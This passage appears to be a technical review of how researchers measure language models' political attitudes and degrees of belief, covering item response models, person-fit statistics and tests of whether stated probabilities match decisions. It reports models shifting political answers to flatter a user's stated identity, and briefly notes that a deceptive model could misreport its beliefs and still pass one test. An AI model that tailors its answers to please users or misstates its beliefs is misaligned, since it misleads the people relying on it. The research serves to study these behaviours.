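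The closed models differed widely. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent. Loaded terms carry different assumptions, so some of these reversals may be reasonable responses to slightly different questions.

The format of the answer also matters. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models answer very differently when they must pick an option than when they can answer freely. In the newer study, the open models' multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side of an issue in about 71 percent of cases.

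The evidence on language is mixed. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. When they ranked the models from left to right, or from libertarian to authoritarian, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed places between English and one of the other languages. Some of those pairs were nearly tied. The larger shifts mostly remained when the questionnaire was retranslated, so poor translation doesn't explain them.

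All five models nevertheless stayed on the economic left in every language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting advice websites and found almost no differences across five European languages. Labat and colleagues found language effects only on certain questions. A researcher therefore can't assume that French and English answers are comparable, or that they will differ.

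Cues about who is asking have larger effects. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers about an eighth as far in the other direction.

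Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models assume a left-leaning user when the prompt doesn't mention the user's politics. When asked what answer this unidentified user wanted to hear, the models picked the one Democrats favour 75 percent of the time. A model's report of what it thinks the user wants is weak evidence of what caused its answer, and the answers also had less room to move further left. Still, leaving out the user's politics does not guarantee a neutral question.

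Removing one kind of cue may not be enough. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* and found that the models most easily swayed by a user's stated opinion were not necessarily those most easily swayed by a label for the user's political type. Newer models still respond to such cues. In the tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and Claude Haiku 5.5's differed by 0.61. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

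### Which contradictions to discard

Suppose a model agrees both that the Moon landing was a hoax and that the astronauts found artificial structures on the Moon. If it also agrees with the opposite of each claim when asked in the same format, the contradiction should be discarded. It should also be discarded if either answer reverses when the options are swapped, or if rewording a claim without changing its meaning removes the contradiction.

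When a model gives contradictory answers under different conditions, the researcher should repeat the questions under matching conditions before treating the contradiction as evidence of an underlying stance. If one user wrote in French and the other in English, or only one sounded like a conspiracy theorist, the researcher should ask about both claims in the same language and with the same information about the user. A model that accepts the hoax claim only from people who seem to believe it is adapting to its users. That may matter for judging its sincerity, but it isn't evidence of a lasting attitude to NASA.

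Researchers can discard a contradiction and still use the answers behind it. A model that gives 5 to a claim and 3 to its opposite still leans towards the claim after the correction for habit. If it also leans towards a rival claim, the correction has not explained that inconsistency. Researchers have to make the correction separately for each model and check the result for each question, since one Llama model's answers barely changed on environmental taxes but were close to random on work and leisure.

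## Can many survey answers be reduced to one underlying attitude?

A researcher who has removed the effects of habits and wording may still have some contradictions to explain. Political scientists met the same problem in the 1950s, when they interviewed the same Americans several times and many changed sides between interviews. They have disagreed ever since about whether a lasting attitude lies behind such answers.

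### Three explanations of unstable answers

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart resembled each other about as much as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over the longer period. Converse concluded that many respondents had no position on some issues and picked an answer almost at random. He called these answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to Wikipedia's article *Philip Converse*.

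By contrast, Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that most people do have stable positions and that vague questions measure them badly.

The same figures can fit both accounts. Suppose people's answers correlate at 0.4 over two years and also at 0.4 over four. This would happen if 40 percent of people held a fixed view, split evenly between the two sides, and the other 60 percent flipped a coin each time. It would also happen if everyone had a fixed position and each answer added random error. In that case

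observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true positions,

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true positions. A reliability of 0.4 and a true correlation of 1 give 0.4 over any period. On the first account most people have no opinion, and on the second nobody's opinion ever changes.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) proposes that most people hold many considerations, some for a policy and some against, and answer from whichever come to mind. On this account, they have no single true position to report. Someone might admire astronauts and resent official secrecy, and their answer to a question about NASA will change after a news story about either. Zaller (2012) lists such "top-of-the-head attitudes" among the key ideas of his 1992 book, and names both Converse and Achen among its sources.

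Each account would explain the two Moon answers differently. On Converse's account, the model may have guessed both times. On Achen's, it may have a fixed degree of distrust that two poorly worded questions measured with error. On Zaller and Feldman's, something in each prompt may have made different considerations more prominent.

Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times with its memory switched off, which pollsters can't do with people, who remember their answers. A model with no position should agree about half the time once the order of the options is balanced. A model with a position should lean the same way across many neutral prompts and related questions. If its answers depend on which considerations are prominent, adding a sentence about secrecy before the question should change how often it agrees. The result may differ between issues. *Belief systems today*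 (Kinder, 2006) suggests that attitudes people hold with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes, and one respondent may well have both.

### The two-parameter item response model

If Achen is right, many questions on one subject should reveal a position better than any single question, because random errors partly cancel. The simplest method is to count the answers in one direction. As *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out, a plain count already assumes that every question is equally informative. An item response model estimates how informative each one is. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a respondent says yes to a statement is

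P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's latent position, such as their distrust of NASA. b is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to say yes or no, so extreme statements have a high b. a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the probability of a yes rises around that point. Software usually estimates a and b from the whole sample, then estimates each respondent's θ.

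For example, the mild statement that NASA is slow to publish bad news might have a = 1 and b = −1, while the strong statement that NASA has hidden discoveries on the Moon might have a = 2 and b = 1.

| Distrust of NASA (θ) | Chance of agreeing with the mild statement | Chance of agreeing with the strong statement |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |

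The model predicts that someone with a moderate level of distrust will agree with the first statement and reject the second. The reverse would be unlikely at any level of distrust.

*Measurement Induced Confounding* lists three core assumptions of this model, all of which are doubtful for the Moon claims. One is monotonicity, which means that a higher θ always makes "yes" more likely. But agreement with the structures claim might rise with distrust and then fall, because the most suspicious people think nobody landed on the Moon.

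The model also assumes that the answers depend on a single dimension. A habit of agreeing adds a second, so Meyer and colleagues gave each respondent two numbers, one for the trait and one for the habit.

Local independence means that, among respondents with the same θ, the answer to one statement doesn't help predict the answer to another. Suppose that at some level of distrust the hoax claim and the structures claim each have a 50 percent chance of a "yes". Under local independence, a quarter of respondents at that level would accept both, but respondents who noticed that the claims conflict would never do so. Asking in separate conversations makes one language model's answers separate draws, but it doesn't guarantee local independence. Two language models with equal distrust may still differ on both claims at once, for example because only one of them was trained on a forum that discusses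 both.

### Language models on the scales of American politics

Aldahoul and colleagues applied methods of this kind to language models. The 2026 version of their study compares 43 models with 1,327 members of Congress, 16 Supreme Court justices and 60,000 voters from a 2022 election survey. Prompted to pretend to be a legislator, a judge or a voter, the models voted on 1,221 bills, ruled on 1,749 court cases and answered 46 survey questions.

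The results depend heavily on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, most models looked moderate on the main party dimension. Compared with judges, all the plotted models were to the left of the moderately conservative John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

Individual models also changed rank between roles. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter. Refusals may partly explain this, since it took a side on only 19 percent of the survey questions when the researchers reworded the instruction. The study also used a different statistical method for each group. Even so, a model whose ranking reverses when its role changes is hard to describe with a single political position.

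The voters' survey answers don't reduce neatly to one dimension. The left-right dimension that best summarised them accounted for 32 percent of their variation. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore also scored the models issue by issue, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1.

| | Healthcare | Police | Gun control | Abortion | Immigration | Climate |
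|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.21 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4 | −0.21 | −0.18 | 1.05 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Large | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.26 |

GPT-4o's answers mostly follow a party line, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet's are more liberal than a strong Democrat's on healthcare and about as conservative as a strong Republican's on guns. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 percent are to the right of the average strong Republican.

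These scores are coarser than they look because the survey had only four immigration questions. Of the 39 models in this comparison, 33 scored exactly 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94 on them. Changing one answer can apparently move a model's score about half the distance between the parties.

Early models showed this unevenness too. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine of them about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Even the generally liberal models expressed conservative views on subjects such as religion.

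### Moderate on average

Aldahoul and colleagues compare the language models with moderate voters, whom political scientists also find hard to interpret. A voter can appear moderate on average by holding centrist views on every issue, by having no opinions, or by holding strong opinions that cancel out. They report that one group of researchers concluded that most apparent moderates really are centrists. Another group replied that this was an artefact of the statistical model, and that a mix of strong opposing opinions describes most American voters better.

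A voter who gives a mix of left-wing and right-wing answers may be a centrist or may hold strong opposing opinions. A centrist should accept mild proposals from both parties and reject the extreme ones, while someone with strong opposing opinions will accept an extreme left-wing proposal on one issue and an extreme right-wing one on another. Counting left-wing and right-wing answers can't distinguish the two, because a yes-or-no question forces even a centrist to pick a side.

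In conversations, too, a small average lean can come from liberal and conservative replies that offset each other. Aldahoul and colleagues sent 1,019 political questions from real ChatGPT users to five newer models and had three other models classify the replies. Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest gap between liberal and conservative replies, at 20 percent to 13 percent, and many of these replies were on different subjects. But only 66 percent of its replies were neutral, compared with 76 to 80 percent for three of the other models. The three classifying models agreed only modestly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

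### How stable are these positions?

Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether the instruction's wording affected the voter results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.77 when the new instruction kept the voter role, 0.72 when it dropped the role, and 0.62 when it told the model to answer as a language model.

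The researchers describe the positions as essentially unaffected by the choice of verb in the instruction, which is somewhat generous. If a model splits its answers evenly between "support" and "oppose", a kappa of 0.77 means that about 12 in every 100 answers changed. The averages also leave out models that took a side on fewer than half the questions under any of the instructions. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took no side at all under the new instructions. The check also changed only the instruction, not the policy questions.

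The study also ran the models at temperature 0, and their repeated answers nearly always matched. This doesn't show that the models have firm opinions, because at that setting a model that gives "support" a 51 percent chance answers the same way every time, just like one that gives it 99 percent. Temperature 0 therefore hides the variation between repeated answers that Converse and Achen disagreed about.

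The study examined three model families before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base versions mostly sat near the political centre. After post-training, all three families had moved left, close to the average strong Democrat, so their positions seem to come largely from that training.

None of this is meant as evidence of inner belief. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean regular patterns in what a model says. They describe a model as having a family of these patterns, one for each role and set of instructions, rather than one latent ideology to estimate. Santurkar and colleagues treat the opinions a model expresses as reflections of the people who shaped it.

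### Two measures of inconsistency

To compare the models' consistency with voters', Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then took the variance of each respondent's answers. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. The researchers concluded that the models are about as ideologically consistent as strongly partisan voters.

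The variance of such answers contains less information than this suggests. Every answer squared equals 1, so if m is the respondent's average answer,

variance = 1 − m².

A variance of 0.60 means the absolute value of m is about 0.63, so about 82 percent of the answers fall on one side. For the median voter, the share is about 73 percent. The measure doesn't depend on which answers fall on the other side. A model with 38 liberal and 8 conservative answers gets the same score whether all eight concern guns or are scattered at random. A perfectly consistent centrist who accepts every mild conservative proposal and rejects every extreme one could score 1, the maximum for inconsistency.

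Post-training reduced the share of conservative answers in Llama 3.1 70B from 26 to 17 percent, and by the same arithmetic, that alone accounts for the fall in variance from 0.77 to 0.57. These figures show only that the model's answers became more one-sided. They don't support Aldahoul and colleagues' suggestion that post-training organises the model's positions into a more coherent profile.

The other measure comes from a two-parameter item response model of the same answers. Combining a respondent's answers with a prior distribution for θ gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of θ is given those answers. The standard error is the spread of that distribution. Aldahoul and colleagues plot one divided by the standard error and interpret higher values as more inconsistency.

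This measure can't detect inconsistency either. Write x = 1 for a yes and x = 0 for a no. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers gives

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(θ Σax) / Π(1 + exp(a(θ − b))),

where Σ adds over the questions and Π multiplies over them. The answers enter only through Σax, the sum of the discriminations of the statements the respondent accepted. Two people who answered the same questions and have the same sum get the same posterior and therefore the same standard error, however odd one of the patterns is.

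For example, suppose the mild and the strong statement about NASA both have a = 1, with b still at −1 and 1. Ann accepts only the mild one, and Bob accepts only the strong one. Ann's answers are about 7.4 times as likely as Bob's at every value of θ. This factor cancels when the software compares values of θ, so the software gives Ann and Bob the same estimate with the same standard error.

The standard error mostly reflects where a respondent sits on the scale. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) gives a general formula for a test's precision, which for the two-parameter model becomes Σa²P(1 − P). This expression has no term for the respondent's answers. Precision is highest where many statements have their b, usually near the middle of the scale. This explains why one divided by the standard error was 4.5 for strong partisans and 5.6 for the median voter. Aldahoul and colleagues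 also attribute this ordering to the test's greater precision in the middle, but they treat the number as a measure of inconsistency.

### Person-fit statistics

To find out whether someone's answers fit the model, researchers need a person-fit statistic. These compare the answers a respondent gave with those the model expects from someone at that position. Test companies use them to look for cheating, and survey researchers use them to find careless respondents. A popular one is

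l_z = Σ(x − P) log(P / (1 − P)) / √(ΣP(1 − P)[log(P / (1 − P))]²).

The numerator measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely the answers are than the model predicts. The denominator converts this difference into standard deviations. At θ = 0, Ann's l_z is 0.86 and Bob's is −2.33. On a long questionnaire, a value below about −2 would warn of an unusual pattern, but with two questions these values only illustrate the arithmetic.

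Researchers don't know θ, so they estimate it from the same answers. Because the estimate is fitted to those answers, l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, and the test flags too few people. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay derived a simpler form of it.

Researchers have applied person fit to language models, though mainly in tests of knowledge. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), strong models' answers to medical exam questions mostly fitted the expected order of difficulty, while weak models' answers departed from it more often.

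Answers can also be too regular. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) examined questionnaires about digital skills using infit, a statistic that is near 1 when answers vary as much as the statistical model predicts. Values below 0.70 suggest too little variation. For questions about mobile devices, 53 percent of AI-generated records and 37 percent of human ones fell below that threshold. The gap was smaller for computer skills, at 43 and 38 percent. A language model playing a respondent may follow the stereotype more closely than a real person would.

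For political answers, person fit could help separate centrists from people with strong opposing opinions, since only the centrists' answers should follow the order from mild to extreme. Aldahoul and colleagues report no such test. But if the values of a and b come from American voters, poor fit means that a model combines opinions in a way few Americans do. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's mix of liberal healthcare answers and conservative gun answers might fit poorly for that reason, even though the answers don't contradict each other.

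### What a good fit can establish

A high reliability score does not prove that one attitude lies behind a set of answers. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), early language models' answers to a personality questionnaire had acceptable reliability scores, but a single-factor statistical model fitted them poorly. It fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as human respondents' answers, and both fits were well below the usual standard.

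Even when a single factor fits well, the choice of respondents may have produced it. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted item response models to answers from six systems. Two were ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model, and the other four were copies of these that the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Each system responded 105 times to each of 105 statements, which gives 630 sets of answers from only six systems. Because four of the six had been trained to differ politically, a left-right factor was almost bound to appear.

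Wachter and colleagues' treatment of refusals is more useful. They first modelled whether a system would take a side at all, then modelled the direction of the remaining answers. Ordinary ChatGPT declined to take a side 92.55 percent of the time, compared with under 2 percent for its two retrained copies. A single score based only on the few answers in which ChatGPT took a side would have missed its most obvious behaviour. These systems are old, so the percentages are no guide to current ones.

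The result also depends on which questions are asked. If every statement accuses NASA of something, the factor may measure only a habit of agreeing. Meyer and colleagues could change a model's apparent profile just by selecting different questions.

Even with better questions, a factor describes only how respondents differ. If every model in a sample distrusted NASA equally, that distrust would produce no differences in their answers, and no factor would represent it. The models might still differ in how readily they endorse strong claims, and a single factor for boldness could then fit perfectly. To find a stance that all the models share, researchers have to look at how much the models agree with claims and with their opposites.

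A good fit supports predictions. If θ estimated from half the statements predicts a model's answers to the other half, including reversed statements and new accusations, then one number summarises a real regularity in what the model says. To count as a stance towards NASA, that regularity should also hold across roles and be specific to NASA. Even then, it could come from something the model takes to be true or from a role it plays in all those prompts.

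Survey answers can reflect one underlying attitude even if a model with a single attitude fits them badly. Such a model usually assumes local independence, which means that among people with the same attitude, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Suppose people distrust NASA equally, but each believes a different one of several incompatible stories about it. Believing one story then predicts rejecting the others, which violates local independence only because these people avoid contradicting themselves.

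## Can one degree of belief explain a model's incompatible estimates and choices?

The scales in the last section summarised each respondent's answers to many claims in one number. A narrower task is to look for one number behind a single model's answers about a single fact. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a model takes an event to be, predicts what the model says and chooses. Their example was a model that puts an event at 60 percent and then refuses a two-to-one bet on it.

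### Sixteen questions about one fact

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it reads the transcript of a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether one particular player is a werewolf. In the social science cases, it reads about an experiment and judges whether the average outcome was higher in one condition than in the other.

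For each case the model answers 16 questions, each in its own prompt. Three ask how likely the fact is, one as a number, one in words and one as a choice between five ranges. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 pose a decision with explicit stakes, in three wordings at each of four probability thresholds (one third, 20 percent, 10 percent and 5 percent). At the one-third threshold, the first wording gives the rule to screen if the probability of disease is at least one third. The second states that missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. That bet is worth taking at any probability above one third, so someone indifferent to risk should answer all three wordings the same way.

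Smolin and Wilder then fit a statistical model that gives each case one hidden number, z. The probabilities that the language model states scatter around z, which fixes the scale. For each yes-or-no choice,

logit P(act) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. This is the two-parameter item response model again, with cases in the place of respondents and β, which must be positive, as the discrimination. The model acts half the time when logit(z) = −α/β, and that value of z is its threshold. Each choice has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in a domain. The restriction to such a simple formula matters, because with enough freedom a single number could encode any set of answers at all.

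### How an unchanged belief gives conflicting answers

Suppose z is 0.4 for a patient, β is 2, and the model's threshold for screening is one third, as instructed. The odds of disease are 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which is 4/3 times the threshold odds of 1/2. The odds of acting are therefore (4/3)² = 16/9, and the model screens the patient 64 percent of the time. Now suppose that wording the same choice as a bet moves the threshold to one half, where the odds are 1. The odds of accepting fall to (2/3)² = 4/9, and the model takes the bet 31 percent of the time.

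| Question | Threshold | Chance of acting if β = 2 | Chance of acting if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the patient? | 1/3 | 64% | 95% |
| Accept the bet? | 1/2 | 31% | 2% |

With β at 2, the model would screen the patient and decline the bet in about 44 percent of pairs of answers, and do the reverse in about 11 percent, even though z stays the same. Some of this conflict is random, since a model that answered the same question twice, with its threshold at one third both times, would give different answers 46 percent of the time. The shifted threshold makes one kind of conflict more common than the other, but it takes many answers to detect the difference. A more decisive model with the same shift contradicts itself more often. With β at 10, it would screen the patient and decline the bet 93 percent of the time.

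Smolin and Wilder found shifts of this kind in weaker models, which often acted only at a higher z when the choice was a bet. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the thresholds were closest to the instructed ones and differed little between wordings. Smolin and Wilder don't call the shifts irrational, because someone who dislikes risk may reasonably turn down a bet that pays off on average.

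### Framing effects when the prompt states the odds

In the kidney cases the model has to estimate the risk, so a change of wording might change the estimate. Experiments on gains and losses can rule this out by stating the odds. In a well-known problem from psychology, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option when it is described this way, but they tend to prefer the gamble when the same certain option is described as "400 people will die".

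Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, put four problems of this type to six models that answered without reasoning first. GPT-4.1 took the certain option every time when the wording mentioned gains and 38 percent of the time when it mentioned losses. Llama 4 Maverick took it 84 and 5 percent of the time. Two of the four problems gave the chance of success only as a range, from 10 to 50 percent, so the wording might have affected which figure a model assumed. The other two left little room for beliefs about the odds to vary, so the wording must mostly have changed how the models valued the outcomes or how they turned a view into a choice.

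The effect seems to depend on the kind of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording but models trained to reason were not. Wording may affect advice more than it affects choices between gambles. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a chance of success or a chance of failure, and the wording affected the advice of all seven to some degree. The loss wording raised the models' risk assessments about five times as much when the chance of a good outcome was 20 percent as when it was 80 percent, so adding a constant to every loss-worded answer would not describe the effect.

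### How well the number predicts

To check whether the hidden number z can predict new answers, Smolin and Wilder fit α and β on one set of cases and test them on others. For each new case, they infer z from the three probability questions and use it to predict the 13 choices. They also infer z from the choices and use it to predict the probability answers. They score the predictions with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Predictions from z also accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models did much worse.

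In a harder test, the researchers fit the formula on two of the three wordings and predicted choices in the third, or fit it on two domains and predicted the third, or changed both at once. This requires a single α and β for all the wordings, with the instructed threshold τ written into the formula:

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

For the most capable models, the ranking stayed nearly perfect, and z still explained about 60 to 80 percent of the variation. An observer who learned how such a model bets on werewolves and experiments could therefore predict which patients it would screen. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy, so an observer would need to study them separately in each setting.

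For the best models, a researcher could learn nearly as much by asking only for a probability. The stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of the other 15 answers combined. For example, if those 15 answers had a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability would have a concordance of at least 0.86. In weaker models, the stated probability predicted much less well.

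Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. A second number would help only if some attitude other than the degree of belief varied from case to case, for instance if the model were protective of certain patients whatever their risk. If a model disliked betting by the same amount in every case, the α for the bet questions would already account for that. The result suggests that little else varied between cases in these tasks, but the models may still have other dispositions.

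One number could also predict the 16 answers well even if they didn't come from a common state inside the model. Every prompt about a patient contains the same profile, and old age or diabetes should raise the answer to all the questions. Sixteen unconnected calculators that each estimated the risk fairly accurately would therefore produce answers that one number could predict. This possibility may matter little to interpretationists, who tie having a belief to how well the belief predicts behaviour. However, answers that shared a stretch of reasoning agreed more closely, which the profile alone cannot explain.

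### Could the stated probability be the belief behind the decision?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the model's stated probability could have made the model's decisions. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other, and compare both with the patient's true condition.

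The first test is whether a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 45 patients in the first group turn out to have the disease and only 15 in the second, the decisions must have drawn on something besides the stated 30 percent, which was the same for every patient.

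The second test is whether the model's decisions change with its stated probability. As the probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. With only two options, the rate of diagnosis should never fall. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer the decision, so they look for any assignment of values to the three actions under which the overall shift is in the expected direction.

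Neither test requires knowing how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. A doctor who dreads missing a disease and one who dreads needless treatment will choose differently when the probability of disease is 30 percent. But each should treat all patients with that probability alike, apart from chance, because the patient's details affect the choice only through the probability. This assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. A doctor who was more cautious with elderly patients at the same risk could fail the first test even if she reported her probabilities honestly. Yamin and colleagues accept this because, if values could vary with every detail of the patient, one could justify any decisions by choosing suitable values.

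Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some near-rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. A model that always stated half its real degree of belief could also pass, because halving keeps the patients in the same order. Smolin and Wilder's method could catch that model, since the model's thresholds would be in the wrong place.

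The four clinical tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Yamin and colleagues ran GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on each task, for 16 combinations. All 16 failed the first test, but by very different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15 percent on average for Llama and by about 5 or 6 percent for the others. Heart disease was the hardest task, with reductions of 10 to 22 percent. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, six were compatible with such a shift, and Llama shifted in the wrong direction on fever.

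Some failures on the first test may come from imprecise reporting. If a model rounds both 27 and 33 percent to 30, its decisions can still reflect the difference. Smolin and Wilder avoid relying on one report by inferring z from all 16 answers. In highly capable models, the decisions then added little information about the true outcome beyond what z provided. But those 16 answers include the decisions being tested, which makes their version of the test easier to pass.

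### When the probabilities do not add up

Degrees of belief in different facts must also be consistent with each other to count as probabilities. For instance, if a detail about a patient is missing, the model's probability that the patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities of illness for each possible value of that detail, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is. Yamin and colleagues found that language models usually broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this one.

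Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a profit against incoherent probabilities. When each question had its own conversation, the models' answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule tested. When all the questions came in one conversation, the rate dropped to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the separate conversations lack a persistent common representation, which would be hard to reconcile with one z behind many separate answers. The counts don't establish this, because even a tiny inconsistency allows a Dutch book, and z can rank patients well even if each answer is several points off. A model that can see its first answer can also calculate the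 second from it, so the lower rate within one conversation isn't evidence of a settled belief either.

Asking questions in separate conversations does not always produce large gaps. *Latent Coherence* asked each question separately but included the relevant evidence every time, such as the track record of a news source. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, and thinks its report has a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Asked directly, the model should give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. On such problems, direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated value by less than two percentage points on average. More complicated sets of questions reveal more incoherence, as Andrews and Sarkar found when they added questions that linked two stocks or several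 days.

Part of the incoherence arises when researchers extract a number from the model. *Beyond Calibration* read probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. When it used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word, the model leaned towards "no", rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it asked the model to write down a probability, the model leaned towards "yes", accepting both in 47 pairs and rejecting both in only 10.

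A model can have a single degree of belief even if it overrates whichever statement it is asked about, just as it can hold a view despite a habit of agreeing. If it gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6, its degree of belief in the claim may be 0.55, with 0.15 added to whichever statement the question contains. Smolin and Wilder similarly suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that they do not hold directly as probabilities. The formula for z requires only that answers rise and fall with z in a regular way, so it can fit a model whose stated numbers are incoherent.

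Other violations are harder to reconcile with this picture. *Latent Coherence* put some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging across wordings would shrink them. Gemini's gaps, like those of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, tended to persist on particular problems. Their direction varied by problem, so a constant bias can't explain them. These models may have usable degrees of belief about individual facts that aren't consistent with one another. *OptimismBench* (2026) also finds that success on one probability rule doesn't carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but its estimates moved the wrong way in 29 percent of the checks where they should have moved steadily in one direction.

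### Changing a belief when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule specifies how a coherent degree of belief should change with evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having a disease, and estimates that a positive test is three times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. After a positive test, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of about 0.43. If the model gives 0.3 instead, its estimates are inconsistent.

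Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch, which they call the information processing gap, in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some ways of giving models evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to produce updates that followed a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In the example, if a positive test is only 1.5 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, the right answer is about 0.27, so the incoherent 0.3 is closer to the truth than the coherent 0.43. This would also help explain why one number can predict a model's choices well when its stated probabilities conflict. The choices may rely on a fairly good overall judgement, even if the model estimates the component probabilities badly when asked for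 them.

Models are more consistent when given time to reason. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions about animals and compared the models' probabilities with those implied by the models' own judgements of each question. The two diverged after a few questions when models didn't reason, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten. On a separate task with a simple exact solution, reasoning models came close to that solution regardless of how much evidence they had.

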